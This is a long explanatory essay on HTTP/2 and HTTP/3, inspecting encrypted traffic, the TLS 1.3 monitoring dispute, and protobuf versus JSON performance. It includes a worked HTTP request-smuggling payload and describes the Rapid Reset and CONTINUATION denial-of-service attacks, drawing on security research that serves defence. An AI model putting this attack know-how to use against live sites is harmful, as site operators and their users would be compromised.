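Kamp criticized HTTP/2 again in *HTTP/2.0*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2015. He predicted that HTTP/2 would need much more computing power than HTTP/1.1, especially for large files such as films, and would seem faster only on sites with servers around the world. He wrote that nobody had shown an HTTP/2 program that came close to the full speed of contemporary networks. He also accused the IETF of rushing to approve Google's design out of fear of becoming irrelevant.

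Kamp gave no measurements for the extra computing work. Whether HTTP/2 creates more work overall probably depends on the traffic. Splitting a film into HTTP/2 frames adds work that HTTP/1.1 avoids, but sending a page with dozens of small files over HTTP/2 spares the server from maintaining several connections. The tests by Wang and colleagues partly support him on speed, since many pages gained little. Two of HTTP/2's more ambitious features also disappointed. The 2022 standard drops the original scheme for ranking streams by priority and describes server push, in which a server sends files before the browser requests them, as difficult to use well.

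Kamp's best alternative was to replace cookies with a short session identifier that the user controlled, which would have saved bandwidth and improved privacy whether the protocol was text or binary. As with SIP and H.323, leaving out unnecessary data might have saved more than encoding it compactly.

Google's influence explains how SPDY spread, but it doesn't show that the design was bad or that other companies had no choice. A browser and server negotiate the protocol when they set up an encrypted connection, and can fall back to HTTP/1.1, so site owners could switch one server at a time without cutting anyone off.

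### Adoption and HTTP/3

All the major browsers now support HTTP/2, though only over encrypted connections. In 2012, Kamp doubted that any of the proposals would replace HTTP/1.1 in practice, and he was wrong about browsers. HTTP/2 was adopted rapidly, which http.dev attributes to websites needing no changes. gRPC, a system for calls between services inside data centres, also runs on HTTP/2.

HTTP/3, the next version, is also binary. HTTP/2 runs over TCP, which delivers bytes in order, so one lost packet holds up every stream on the connection, even those whose data has already arrived. HTTP/3 avoids this delay by replacing TCP with QUIC, a transport protocol that tracks each stream separately.

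HTTP/1.1 is still widely used. Google's web crawlers use it by default and switch to HTTP/2 when that saves resources. http.dev's records show Bing's crawler and several AI companies' crawlers using HTTP/2. Much of the remaining HTTP/1.1 traffic runs between a website's own servers, where visitors don't see it. There is now a security argument against using a text protocol for those connections.

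### Two servers, two endings

Large websites usually place a front-end server between their visitors and the back-end servers that produce the pages. The front end often sends many visitors' requests one after another over a shared connection, so both servers must agree on where each request ends. HTTP/1.1 has more than one way to mark the end. A `Content-Length` header gives the size of the body in bytes. A `Transfer-Encoding: chunked` header means the body comes in pieces, each with its own length, and ends with a piece of length zero.

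An attacker can send a request that uses both:

```
POST /search HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Content-Length: 31
Transfer-Encoding : chunked

0

GET /offers HTTP/1.1
X: y
```

Suppose the front end ignores the `Transfer-Encoding` line because of the stray space before the colon. It counts 31 bytes after the first blank line and forwards everything as one request. The back end tolerates the space, reads the zero as the end of the request, and keeps the remaining 26 bytes as the start of another. When the next visitor's request arrives on the shared connection, the back end attaches it to those 26 bytes and returns the page the attacker chose.

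Security researchers call this request smuggling. PortSwigger's *The Desync Endgame Begins* explains that an attacker can use it to make a site log visitors in to other people's accounts, or to plant malicious code in the site's cache and steal passwords. The example also supports Peon's side of the 2013 dispute, because a person can read every character of the request and still not know where a particular server will end it.

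James Kettle, research director at the web security company PortSwigger, publicized the threat in 2019 and used it to compromise PayPal's login page. Many sites then began blocking the known attack patterns. Kettle's *HTTP/1.1 must die* (2025) shows that this often hid the disagreement between servers without removing it. Several of his new attacks use the `Expect` header, which lets a client ask whether the server will accept a request before sending its body. This adds another step at which the two servers can get out of sync.

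A flaw in the network of the content delivery company Cloudflare exposed more than 24 million websites to complete takeover. Another researcher, Wannes Verwimp, came across it while investigating a single site, and Cloudflare fixed it within hours of the report. A similar flaw at Akamai took 65 days to resolve fully after Kettle contacted the company. By the time Kettle published, companies had paid slightly over $350,000 in rewards for the findings.

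Kettle recommends using HTTP/2 between the front end and the back end, where its built-in lengths leave no doubt about where a message ends. Using it only between the browser and the front end can make matters worse, because the front end then has to translate each request into HTTP/1.1, which introduces yet another length.

Translating HTTP/2 into HTTP/1.1 creates a second danger. HPACK encodes the length of each header value, so a value can contain a line break. If the front end copies that value into HTTP/1.1 unchanged, the back end will read the text after the break as a new header. Thomson and Benfield therefore require servers to check header fields before translating them.

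In 2025, Kettle listed the web server nginx and the delivery services Akamai, CloudFront and Fastly among the products that couldn't yet use HTTP/2 to connect to back-end servers. In *HTTP/2 support for reverse-proxy*, a thread on nginx's forum, a reply to a user's question quoted an older view that there was little sense in adding this feature. nginx has since added it, but Help Net Security's *What changed in nginx 1.30.0* reports that HTTP/1.1 remains the default, and that nginx now reuses back-end connections unless configured not to. PortSwigger recommends turning off this reuse on HTTP/1.1 to reduce the risk of request smuggling, though this may slow a site down.

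Amos Jeffries, a developer of the web proxy Squid, disputes part of Kettle's case. In *What about http 1 must die?*, Jeffries (2025) calls the attacks theoretical flaws that depend on badly designed software, and says that following the standard's security rules prevents a number of them. Kettle agrees that the attacks all exploit bugs in particular programs, but his successful attacks on working websites show that they are more than theoretical. Strict parsing can also break old programs that send malformed requests. Amazon's cloud service told Kettle that it had left one known weakness in place to avoid this.

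A protocol that allows two conflicting lengths for the same message is open to request smuggling, whether it is text or binary. A text protocol with one strict way to give the length would avoid most of the problem. HTTP/2 let designers start again with a single rule, which they could hardly impose on the thousands of existing HTTP/1.1 programs. The variety of software that Lear valued had become a weakness, because every new parser could read the same request differently from the others.

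Binary framing can fail too. In May 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42926* described a flaw in nginx's new HTTP/2 support that could let an attacker insert extra frame headers into the traffic to a back-end server. The flaw affected only sites with a particular combination of settings.

### Overloading an HTTP/2 server

HTTP/2 has had more trouble with denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker gives a server so much work that it can't serve anyone else. Kamp warned in 2012 that SPDY gave clients many ways to use up a server's resources. Thomson and Benfield list several such ways in HTTP/2. For instance, a server must answer every PING frame and acknowledge every change of settings, and an attacker can send huge numbers of either.

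Researchers disclosed a more damaging attack, Rapid Reset, in 2023. An HTTP/2 client can cancel a request without closing the connection, which is useful when a visitor leaves a page before it has loaded. In Rapid Reset, an attacker repeatedly opens a stream and immediately cancels it. Each cancelled stream stops counting towards the limit on open streams, but the server may already have started work on the request. http.dev reports that attackers used this to produce record volumes of traffic. Servers can defend against the attack by limiting how fast a client may open and cancel streams.

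The CONTINUATION flood, which followed in 2024, exploits the way HTTP/2 splits long headers into frames. A flag marks the last frame of a set of headers. If an attacker keeps sending frames without setting the flag, a server with no limit keeps storing or decoding them until it runs out of memory or processing time. The flaw affected Node.js, Apache, Envoy and Go's web library, among others.

Both attacks exploit features that HTTP/2 added, and a text protocol with the same features could have the same flaws. Kettle considers the attacks less serious than request smuggling, which can give an attacker control of a site, and notes that HTTP/1.1 also has denial-of-service flaws. PortSwigger adds that such attacks matter less on the connection between a site's front end and back end, which is where it most wants sites to use HTTP/2.

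## How do engineers inspect traffic they cannot read directly?

Websites adopted encryption for security, and it hid both text and binary traffic from the network. Engineers can still read the traffic with the connection's keys, a program that decodes the format and sometimes a schema. In practice, whoever runs either endpoint can read the messages and decide who else can.

### Text and binary look alike when encrypted

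Web connections use TLS (Transport Layer Security) for encryption. The two programs agree on secret keys in an opening exchange, the handshake, and then send their data in encrypted records. Take the request for the home page of www.example.com, which needs 41 bytes in HTTP/1.1 and 26 in HTTP/2. If each version travels in its own record under TLS 1.3, the current version, someone recording the network sees this:

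```
17 03 03 00 3A   then 58 unreadable bytes     (HTTP/1.1)
17 03 03 00 2B   then 43 unreadable bytes     (HTTP/2)
```

The five readable bytes identify the record as encrypted data and give its length. The encrypted part is 17 bytes longer than the request because TLS adds a byte for the content type and usually a 16-byte code for detecting tampering. An observer can't find the word GET in the first record or the byte 82 in the second.

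*Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018) describes how network and application teams inside companies trace a failed transaction by reading the XML in the packets. Although XML is text, the teams can't read it if they can't decrypt the payload.

### Recovering one request

Engineers use a packet dissector, a program that splits recorded traffic into labeled fields. The best known is Wireshark, which is free and can decode thousands of protocols. Wireshark also needs keys from one of the endpoints to read an encrypted request.

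Many TLS programs, including Firefox, Chrome and curl, can write their secrets to a text file as they generate them. Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026), in *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS*, document the format, which began in NSS, the security library that Firefox uses. Each line contains a label, a random number that identifies the connection, and the secret. This line comes from their example, with the middle of each number cut out:

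```
CLIENT_TRAFFIC_SECRET_0 cf34899b...b43593a0 e9ca165b...51a34c02
```

Suppose an engineer has recorded the whole connection to www.example.com and has its key file. The browser's first message, which is unencrypted, contains a 32-byte random number. Wireshark looks up this number in the key file to find the connection's secrets. It gets the cipher from the server's reply, because the key file doesn't include it. Wireshark then derives a key from the client's secret and decrypts the 43 bytes to get the 26 bytes of HTTP/2. Decryption depends on each record's position, so Wireshark also has to count the earlier records.

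The HTTP/2 rules take care of the rest. The frame header gives the length and the stream number, and the HPACK tables supply the headers. An encrypted request has the byte 87, for https, where the earlier example had 86. Wireshark can now display:

```
:method: GET
:scheme: https
:path: /
:authority: www.example.com
```

None of these steps involves guessing, whereas interpreting a language model's internal states with the tools researchers use does. *Wireshark 2.0 Tips for HTTP 1/2 Analysis* (Takeshita, 2016) demonstrated the procedure on recorded traffic from an Akamai test page. Once the recording and key file were available, the user only had to select the key file in Wireshark's settings.

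If something is missing, the engineer may recover only part of the exchange:

| Missing item | What the engineer still has |
|---|---|
| All the keys | Addresses, sizes, timing and usually the site's name |
| The server's traffic secret | Requests without their responses |
| The TLS handshake | Keys, but no easy way to match them to the connection or its cipher |
| An earlier packet of headers | References such as `BE`, with nothing to look up |
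| An HTTP/2 decoder | Decrypted bytes in hexadecimal |
| The schema of a protobuf payload | Field numbers and possible values, without names |

The keys also let an inspector do more than read traffic. TLS encrypts and decrypts with the same key, so anyone who obtains the keys while a connection is open may be able to alter its data or insert more. Thomson and colleagues therefore forbid key logging in production systems.

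### Decoding gRPC messages

Decryption may reveal another binary layer. If the connection carries gRPC calls, the body of a request might be `00 00 00 00 03 08 96 01`. The first byte means the message is uncompressed, and the next four give its length, which is 3. The remaining bytes are the protobuf encoding of a = 150.

The HTTP/2 path identifies the service and method, for example `/shop.Prices/Set`. An engineer with the matching .proto file can look up the type of message this method takes and decode it in full. Wireshark does this lookup automatically once the user gives it a folder of .proto files.

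An engineer without the schema file may be able to get the schema from the server. gRPC's optional server reflection feature lets a client request a list of the server's services and their message definitions. The command-line tool grpcurl uses reflection to convert a request typed in JSON to protobuf and print the reply as JSON. This is almost as convenient as typing commands over Telnet. But the server's owner has to turn reflection on, and may not want to show strangers everything the server can do. Reflection also returns the server's current schema, which may not match older recordings of traffic.

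As a last resort, engineers can decode the message without a schema. The standard protobuf compiler does this with its `--decode_raw` option, which, like Protoscope, prints `1: 150` and leaves the field's name and type uncertain. Names, dates and web addresses in a message often make its purpose clear, but a message of small integers offers few such clues.

### Records made at the endpoints

Engineers who control an endpoint often don't need to decrypt anything. A browser's developer tools can list its requests with their headers, responses and timing, because the browser handles the data before encryption and after decryption. The list looks much the same for HTTP/1.1 and HTTP/2. But it covers only that browser and leaves out most network events, such as lost packets. For HTTP/2, haxx.se recommends Wireshark or curl, which can print the headers it sends and receives.

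Endpoint records matter more with QUIC, the transport protocol beneath HTTP/3, because QUIC encrypts much of the information that TCP leaves visible, including acknowledgments. *Debugging Modern Web Protocols with qlog* points out that network operators can use QUIC recordings only if the endpoints' owners share keys or decrypted traces.

qlog is a common format in which QUIC programs record events such as sending a packet or detecting a loss. The draft standard, *qlog* (Marx, Niccolini and colleagues, 2026), uses JSON by default, so a protocol that is binary and encrypted on the wire can leave a text record on disk. To start logging, a user sets an environment variable, QLOGDIR, to the folder where the files should go. A program can write a separate file for each connection, and analysis tools can combine the client's and server's files to show both ends of the exchange.

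A qlog file contains only the events that the program's developers chose to record, and a program with limited space may overwrite the earliest ones. A bug can also make the log differ from what the program sent, and a packet recording would reveal the difference. The log can also expose private data. The qlog draft warns that access to qlog can be equivalent to reading the plaintext, and it recommends encrypting the files, restricting access and limiting how long they are kept.

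### Three kinds of inspector

The owner of an endpoint, such as a browser or server, has the plaintext and can log it, export the keys or turn on reflection. A network operator carries the packets and can read their addresses, but it normally has no keys and needs an endpoint owner's help to read the payload. An outside party, such as a regulator or researcher, usually needs someone else to provide both a recording of the traffic and the means to read it. Eavesdroppers are also outside parties, and encryption is meant to leave them with nothing useful.

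Operators lost the most from encryption, and Moriarty and Morton collected their complaints. When a customer reports a choppy video, for example, the operator first has to find out whether the network is at fault. TLS leaves the TCP headers visible, and these often provide enough information to tell, because they show delays, lost packets and whether the receiver has stopped accepting data. But TLS hides the application's error messages, so finding the cause takes longer. IPsec encrypts at a lower level and hides the TCP headers too.

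Mobile operators also find it harder to tell a video call from a download, which they may want to do to give the call priority. Operators have fewer ways to filter out attack traffic and can no longer keep local copies of popular files. Moriarty and Morton present these as the operators' views and don't endorse every practice they describe. Their case relies more on operators' experience and expectations than on measurements.

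The argument for privacy is that if an operator can read traffic to diagnose faults, anyone else on its path can read it too. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government and its allies in 2013, companies including Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their own data centres, and the IETF declared pervasive monitoring an attack. Some Internet providers had also abused their access by blocking encryption between mail servers, or by adding identifiers to traffic so that advertisers could track customers. Moriarty and Morton acknowledge that operators' own practices gave application companies a reason to encrypt.

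Encryption shifted control over who could read traffic from the network's operators to the endpoints' owners. Large enterprises were unusual in being both, and TLS 1.3 changed how they could inspect their own traffic.

### The dispute over TLS 1.3

In TLS 1.2, a client could choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's public RSA key. Anyone with the matching private key could recover the secret and decrypt the session, even from an old recording. So banks and other enterprises copied their servers' private keys to monitoring equipment, which decrypted a copy of the traffic without slowing the connection.

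TLS 1.3 removed this method. In an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection, each side generates a temporary secret for a calculation called a Diffie-Hellman exchange and then discards it. A thief who later steals the server's long-term key can't use it to read recorded traffic, a property called forward secrecy. For the same reason, the enterprises could not use their copied keys to decrypt this traffic passively.

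In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry group, asked the IETF's TLS working group to delay the standard. BITS represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. Kennedy wrote that these companies used passive decryption to detect malware and fraud, and to trace a transaction across many servers when something failed. The law also required them to store the communications of certain employees, such as brokers, so that investigators could read them later.

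Kennedy rejected the available alternatives. Monitoring software would have to run constantly on every endpoint, and a supervised employee might tamper with it. Exporting keys from a busy server would be difficult because nobody knows in advance which session will matter. Equipment that intercepts each connection would add delay and another possible point of failure at every layer.

The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) answered no, because the group was trying to build a more secure Internet. He added that RSA key transport had disappeared from the specification about a dozen drafts earlier. The banks had asked for a major change when the work was nearly finished.

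Supporters of the banks then proposed letting a server reuse one Diffie-Hellman key and give a copy to its monitoring equipment. At a meeting in July 2017, the chairs asked people to hum if they wanted to work on data-centre visibility. The room was evenly split, according to Russ Housley (2017), a former chair of the IETF. One objection was that a client couldn't tell such a server from one that provided forward secrecy.

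Housley and Droms (2017) tried to answer this objection in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, which proposed an extension that both client and server had to accept. When the IETF debated it the following March (IETF minutes, 2018), supporters wanted live decryption for fraud monitoring and later decryption for troubleshooting. Critics replied that a client still wouldn't know who received its keys, and that governments might force operators to hand over the keys. One speaker doubted the extension would stop data theft, since an attacker inside the network could also steal the newly readable traffic. Kathleen Moriarty, who co-edited the account of operators' losses, suggested restricting the extension to connections between servers in a data centre. The presenters declined because some of their clients were outside the data centre. The group found no consensus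 to adopt the extension.

The banks' supporters had more success at ETSI, a European standards body. In late 2018, it released eTLS, a variant of TLS 1.3 with reusable keys. ETSI (2018) said industry needed it for compliance, troubleshooting and detecting attacks. The IETF objected to the name, and ETSI changed it to Enterprise Transport Security.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the variant "snake oil". It warned that public websites might adopt the weaker method, deliberately or by accident, and expose billions of people's data. It also argued that companies could record what they needed on their own servers and remove passwords before storing anything.

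The EFF's suggestion is sound if the servers produce good logs. Moriarty and Morton report that many didn't, and that endpoints often couldn't capture enough traffic to trace faults in large applications. But they mention large enterprises that had used endpoint monitoring effectively, so Kennedy was too pessimistic about at least one alternative. The banks still had access to the plaintext on their servers, but their network and security teams had lost a cheap and familiar way to read it without changing those servers.

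### What enterprises could use instead

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with security companies and banks to show how an enterprise could inspect TLS 1.3 traffic in its own data centres. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes the three approaches they tested.

With the first, the server uses the same Diffie-Hellman key for every connection during a set period, and the monitoring equipment has a copy. This is close to the proposal that had divided the IETF, except that the server replaces the key frequently. Anyone who steals the key can read every session from that period.

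In the second approach, software on the server captures the key for each session and sends it to a central store. A decryption tool uses the random number from the handshake to find the right key, as Wireshark does. The store grows with the number of connections and can become very large. NIST says this approach preserves forward secrecy, while Thomson and colleagues say that recording keys removes it. They differ because stealing the server's long-term key still wouldn't let a thief decrypt old recordings, but stealing the contents of the key store would.

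The third approach places a middlebox between the client and server. The middlebox has a separate TLS connection with each and reads the data passing between them. The US National Security Agency has warned about this kind of inspection in an advisory quoted in Schneier on Security's *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (2019). If attackers gain control of a middlebox that can issue certificates, they can impersonate legitimate services to every computer that trusts it.

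NIST's *Now Available* concludes that enterprises can get the visibility they need while using TLS 1.3. The tests support this in principle, but they ran in a laboratory with a few web, database and mail servers, so they don't resolve Kennedy's concern about scale.

### How late the tools were, and who paid

Protocol developers got their tools early because they needed them to make their own programs work. Takeshita was teaching people to read HTTP/2 in Wireshark about a year after the standard came out. By 2020, a year before the IETF published QUIC, 12 of 18 QUIC implementations supported qlog, according to slides from the IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart. Facebook was already storing more than 30 billion qlog events a day.

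Formal standards took much longer. Programs had used the key file format informally for years before Thomson and colleagues published it, about eight years after TLS 1.3, and qlog was still a draft in July 2026.

Enterprises waited longest for official guidance. NIST's project was already on the agenda in July 2017, according to Housley's report. The IETF announced the approval of TLS 1.3 in March 2018, according to its minutes from that week, but the final NIST guide (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2025) appeared only in September 2025, seven and a half years later. Until then, enterprises had to either stay on TLS 1.2 or find another way to inspect TLS 1.3, as a draft of the guide explains (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, 2025). Commercial inspection tools existed before the guide was finished.

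Different groups built and funded these tools. Volunteers wrote much of Wireshark, while companies such as Riverbed and Sysdig employed its founder, Gerald Combs. University researchers in Belgium developed qlog and its analysis tools, and surveyed 28 QUIC specialists about them in *Debugging QUIC and HTTP/3 with qlog and qvis* (Marx, Piraux and colleagues, 2020). Internet companies paid to add qlog to their own software. Fastly's *Debugging QUIC with H2O and QLog* describes an adapter that converts the company's existing server traces into qlog, which was hard mainly because the two formats describe the same events differently.

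NIST worked on the enterprise guide with vendors such as F5, NETSCOUT and Mira Security, which supplied products for the tests. Its authors include Housley and staff from JPMorgan Chase and US Bank. An enterprise that adopts one of the approaches has to pay for its own decryption equipment and, if it stores keys, for a system to protect them.

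## How much does binary encoding save inside large companies?

A company that runs both ends of a connection can give its engineers the keys and schemas they need to read every message. It therefore loses less readability by switching to a binary encoding than the operators of a public protocol would, and it can repeat the savings across thousands of servers. Published measurements show that binary encoding greatly reduces message size and decoding time, but reduces the cost of running a whole service much less.

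### Calls between services

Large applications consist of many programs, called services, that run on different machines. A remote procedure call, or RPC, lets one service run a function on another much as it would run its own. For example, the program that builds a shop's web pages might call `GetPrice(150)` to get the price of item 150. The RPC software serializes the number, sends it with the function's name, and waits. The software on the other machine deserializes the number, runs the function, and sends back the serialized price.

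The data has to be converted to a common format because the second machine can't read the first one's memory, and its program may be in a different language (Karandikar, Leary and colleagues, *A Hardware Accelerator for Protocol Buffers*, 2021).

When one company owns both services, they can use the same schema. An engineer defines the messages in a .proto file, and a compiler generates the code for reading and writing them in each language. Teams can still upgrade their services at different times, because old protobuf code ignores newer fields.

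Schemas change slowly even when one company controls them. Google released version 3 of the protobuf schema language in 2016, but Karandikar and colleagues found that 96 percent of the protobuf data Google's servers processed still used version 2.

### What protobuf costs Google

Karandikar and colleagues used a profiler that samples machines across Google's data centres and records their processor activity. They found that protobuf operations took 9.6 percent of all CPU cycles, and that C++ programs accounted for 88 percent of that work. These programs used 2.2 percent of Google's total cycles for deserialization and 1.25 percent for serialization, or 3.45 percent together. Much of the rest was used for other work in the protobuf library, such as creating message objects in memory.

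The 9.6 percent is the share of Google's processor cycles that protobuf uses. The saving compared with JSON is unknown because nobody ran the same services on JSON. Google would have needed about 6.9 percent more computing if JSON had taken three times as many cycles as protobuf for the C++ conversions, and about 0.7 percent more if it had taken 1.2 times as many.

Most of the sampled messages were tiny, with 24 percent at 8 bytes or smaller, 56 percent at 32 bytes or smaller, and 93 percent at 512 bytes or smaller. But a few large messages held much of the data. Messages over 32 kilobytes made up only 0.08 percent of the sample but contained at least 13.7 times as many bytes as all the messages of 8 bytes or smaller.

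More than half of the fields were variable-length integers, or varints, but strings and raw bytes made up over 92 percent of the data. Protobuf copies strings and raw bytes unchanged, which is fast. In tests by Karandikar and colleagues, a processor handled a large block of bytes 100 to 500 times faster per byte than small fields such as short varints. Most of Google's conversion time therefore goes to small fields that make up little of the data.

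Remote calls accounted for only 35.2 percent of the serialization cycles and 16.3 percent of the deserialization cycles. The rest came from other uses, such as writing data to storage and reading it back. Applied to the C++ figures, these shares put serialization and deserialization for remote calls at about 0.8 percent of Google's cycles.

*A Cloud-Scale Characterization of Remote Procedure Calls* (Seemakhupt, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar figure at Google. The overhead of remote calls took 7.1 percent of CPU cycles, including 1.2 percent for serialization, 1.7 percent for networking and 3.1 percent for compression. Although the messages were already in a binary format, Google used more than twice as many cycles to compress them as to serialize them.

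Faster serialization would hardly shorten a typical call. Seemakhupt and colleagues found that queues, networking and RPC processing together took only 2 percent of a call's time on average, and the application took the rest. These overheads could take up most of the time in the slowest calls, but much of that delay came from waiting in queues and sending data over long distances.

Facebook's experience was similar to Google's. Karandikar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which serialization and deserialization took more than 6 percent of cycles on average across seven of Facebook's main services.

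### Two companies that replaced JSON

LinkedIn's services exchanged JSON through more than 50,000 endpoints, the addresses where programs call a service. LinkedIn engineers Karthik Ramgopal and Aman Gupta said JSON used too much bandwidth and took too long to process. LinkedIn decided to use protobuf instead.

All of these services used Rest.li, LinkedIn's framework for web-style calls, so the engineers could add protobuf to it without rewriting each service. Rest.li already had schemas in its own language, and the engineers used them to generate tables of names that programs could use to build protobuf schemas. Servers downloaded these tables as needed, while LinkedIn built them into its website and mobile apps. The team then gradually switched clients to protobuf by changing a setting in their HTTP headers.

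InfoQ's *LinkedIn Adopts Protocol Buffers for Microservices Integration and Reduces Latency* reports that throughput rose by an average of 6.25 percent for responses and 1.77 percent for requests. If throughput determines how many machines a service needs, these gains would let LinkedIn do the same work with about 5.9 and 1.7 percent fewer machines, respectively.

The better-known figure is a 60 percent cut in latency, the time a caller waits for a response. This was the largest improvement, and it applied to large payloads. The summary of DZone's *Improving Efficiency* omits both details, saying only that LinkedIn "reportedly improved its latency by 60%".

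Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, also measured a much larger gain in one step than in the whole process. In 2019, it replaced JSON with protobuf in the service that supplies Jira's issues, the records of tasks and bugs. Atlassian reports these results:

| What Atlassian measured | Change with protobuf |
|---|---|
| Size of the data | About 80 percent smaller |
| Deserialization time, slowest 1 percent | About 33 times faster |
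| Serialization time, slowest 1 percent | About 4 times faster |
| Total time to get an issue, slowest 10 percent | About 20 percent faster |
| Size of the cache cluster | 55 percent smaller |

If deserialization became 33 times faster and nothing else changed, a 20 percent drop in total time means that deserialization originally took about a fifth of the total. Even an infinitely fast decoder could not have saved much more than that 20 percent.

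The saving in memory was more useful to Atlassian, because the amount of data determined the size of its cache. But some of the saving came from no longer storing fields that had no value, which the engineers could also have done in JSON. They say this change substantially improved storage efficiency.

The change also caused two unexpected problems. Response times rose at first because the cache, memcached, had set aside most of its memory for larger items, and the system took weeks to readjust. Protobuf also encodes an empty record as zero bytes, which the receiving program treated as a missing response until Atlassian fixed the bug.

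### LinkedIn's move to gRPC

LinkedIn later decided to replace Rest.li with gRPC, which uses protobuf and HTTP/2. Ramgopal and Chen give several reasons besides speed in *gRPC Migration Automation at LinkedIn*. Rest.li couldn't stream data or set a deadline for a chain of calls, and it had poor support for languages other than Java. Almost nobody outside LinkedIn helped maintain it. Some of its slowness came from how it built web addresses and inspected its own code while running, so a new encoding alone wouldn't fix those problems.

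LinkedIn's executives first rejected the move away from Rest.li as too expensive. The engineers had estimated that it would occupy many developers for three years, so they automated it. Their tools translate each old schema into a .proto file and generate a bridge that lets a service answer calls in both the old and new protocols. Clients can then switch one at a time, and the team can return them to Rest.li if something goes wrong.

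The engineers tested the bridge on the service that supplies members' profiles. Latency fell slightly despite the extra translation, while memory use rose a little. Coordinating 2,000 services in separate code repositories was harder, because one schema could depend on others up to 20 levels deep. Removing the bridge afterwards meant changing about 20 million lines of code. LinkedIn planned to use generative AI for this, and its early systems were 70 to 80 percent accurate.

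InfoQ's *QCon London* (2024) described the migration as ongoing in April 2024. LinkedIn has since stopped adding features to Rest.li and says it will retire the public code once its services have moved. According to Ramgopal, faults took about as long to detect and repair as before, because the team had also moved its alerts and dashboards and added more logging.

gRPC adds costs of its own. Engineers at Momento, a company that provides caches, described theirs in slides for a 2026 USENIX conference. They gained 20 to 30 percent more throughput by keeping gRPC streams open instead of starting a new one for each call. The HTTP/2 library still caused delays, so they replaced gRPC on that connection with software that sends messages directly over TCP.

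### How much compression narrows the gap

In *A Benchmark of JSON-compatible Binary Serialization Specifications*, Viotti and Kinderkhedia (2022) compared the sizes of 27 JSON documents in 13 binary formats. They chose documents of different sizes and structures from a public collection, so the results don't necessarily represent traffic inside a company. They also tested three compression programs and used the best result for each document.

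| Comparison with JSON | Protobuf, median saving | Protobuf larger | MessagePack, median saving | MessagePack larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither compressed | 70.6% | 1 of 27 | 22.7% | 0 of 27 |
| Only JSON compressed | 67.0% | 6 of 27 | 7.5% | 13 of 27 |
| Both compressed | 46.4% | 0 of 27 | 7.5% | 10 of 27 |

MessagePack is binary but keeps the field names, and most of its advantage over JSON disappears when the sender compresses the JSON. Protobuf saves far more because the schema lets it leave out the field names. So a company gains more from sharing schemas than from binary encoding itself.

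For one repetitive document, uncompressed protobuf was more than three times the size of compressed JSON. Compression usually made JSON documents under 100 bytes larger.

This matters for a company like Google, where most messages are tiny. At the median saving, a 32-byte protobuf message would take about 109 bytes as JSON, which is too small to compress much on its own. A sender can compress many small messages together, but it may have to delay the first while it waits for others.

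Compression also takes processor time, as Google's figures show. Raymond's advice to keep text and compress it therefore works well for large files and slow networks, but less well for billions of short calls between nearby machines.

### Fast parsers and slow languages

A small message isn't necessarily quick to process. *Streaming Technologies and Serialization Protocols* (2024) found that text formats were the slowest to serialize, while Protobuf and Cap'n Proto, another binary format that uses schemas, were the fastest. Cap'n Proto is quick because it stores data arranged almost as it is in a program's memory. But in Viotti and Kinderkhedia's tests, this arrangement made documents a median of only 1.9 percent smaller than JSON, and 12 of the 27 documents became larger.

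Parsing JSON can also be much faster than people tend to assume. *Parsing Gigabytes of JSON per Second* (Langdale and Lemire, 2019) describes simdjson, a C++ parser that can process gigabytes of JSON per second on one processor core. It uses at most a quarter as many instructions as RapidJSON, which is already a fast parser.

An ordinary parser reads one character at a time and decides what to do next. The processor predicts each decision and loses time when a prediction is wrong. simdjson avoids most of these decisions by working in two stages. It first examines the text in blocks of 64 bytes, using instructions that compare 32 characters at once, and records where each value and punctuation mark begins. For `{"a":150}`, it would record positions 0, 1, 4, 5 and 8. In the second stage, it goes straight to those positions and converts the name and the number.

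Keiser and Lemire (2023), in *On-Demand JSON*, reduced the work further by converting only the values that a program requests. The drawback is that simdjson may miss an error in a value it skips. They report results from a public benchmark in which each program adds up the coordinates in a large JSON file:

| Parser or language | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| simdjson On-Demand, C++ | 0.067 |
| Serde, Rust | 0.11 |
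| RapidJSON, C++ | 0.25 |
| Go | 0.86 |
| Nlohmann, C++ | 1.3 |
| Python | 1.5 |

The slowest program took 22 times as long as the fastest on the same text. Two of the C++ parsers differed by a factor of 19, so the choice of parser can matter as much as the choice of language. A company with a slow JSON parser might get much of the benefit of protobuf by replacing that one library, and its messages would stay readable.

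However, speeds in gigabytes per second can overstate JSON's performance relative to protobuf. If the same record is 70.6 percent smaller in protobuf, a JSON parser has to process 3.4 times as many bytes per second to parse records at the same rate. simdjson also does best on large documents, whereas most of Google's messages are short.

The programming language affects the comparison because some languages have better tools for one format. JavaScript engines have a built-in JSON parser in compiled code, while protobuf libraries have usually run as ordinary JavaScript. Krebs (2017), in *Beating JSON performance with Protobuf*, found that protobuf was still faster in JavaScript. But The System Design Newsletter reports a latency difference of only 4 percent between protobuf and compressed JSON when one of the two services uses JavaScript, compared with a sixfold improvement when one uses Java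 and the other Python. Viotti and Kinderkhedia didn't measure speed because they consider it a property of each implementation, not of the format.

### What a 2 percent saving is worth

Suppose replacing JSON with protobuf reduces a company's computing work by 2 percent, close to LinkedIn's gain for requests. Assume each server costs $5,000 a year to own and run, and the change takes three engineers a year at $250,000 each. These prices are illustrative.

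| | 1,000 servers | 100,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Servers saved | 20 | 2,000 |
| Annual saving | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Time to recover $750,000 | 7.5 years | 27 days |

At these prices, a company needs 7,500 servers to recover the cost within a year. If unreadable messages add enough debugging to take up half an engineer's time, they cost a further $125,000 a year. The smaller company would then lose money every year, while the larger one would give up just over 1 percent of its saving.

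The larger company has this advantage only if the cost of the change grows more slowly than the number of servers. If converting 100 times as many servers cost 100 times as much, both companies would need 7.5 years. LinkedIn kept its first migration manageable by changing a framework that all its services shared, and it automated the second for the same reason. A company starting a new system avoids the migration cost, so protobuf can make sense even if the company is smaller.

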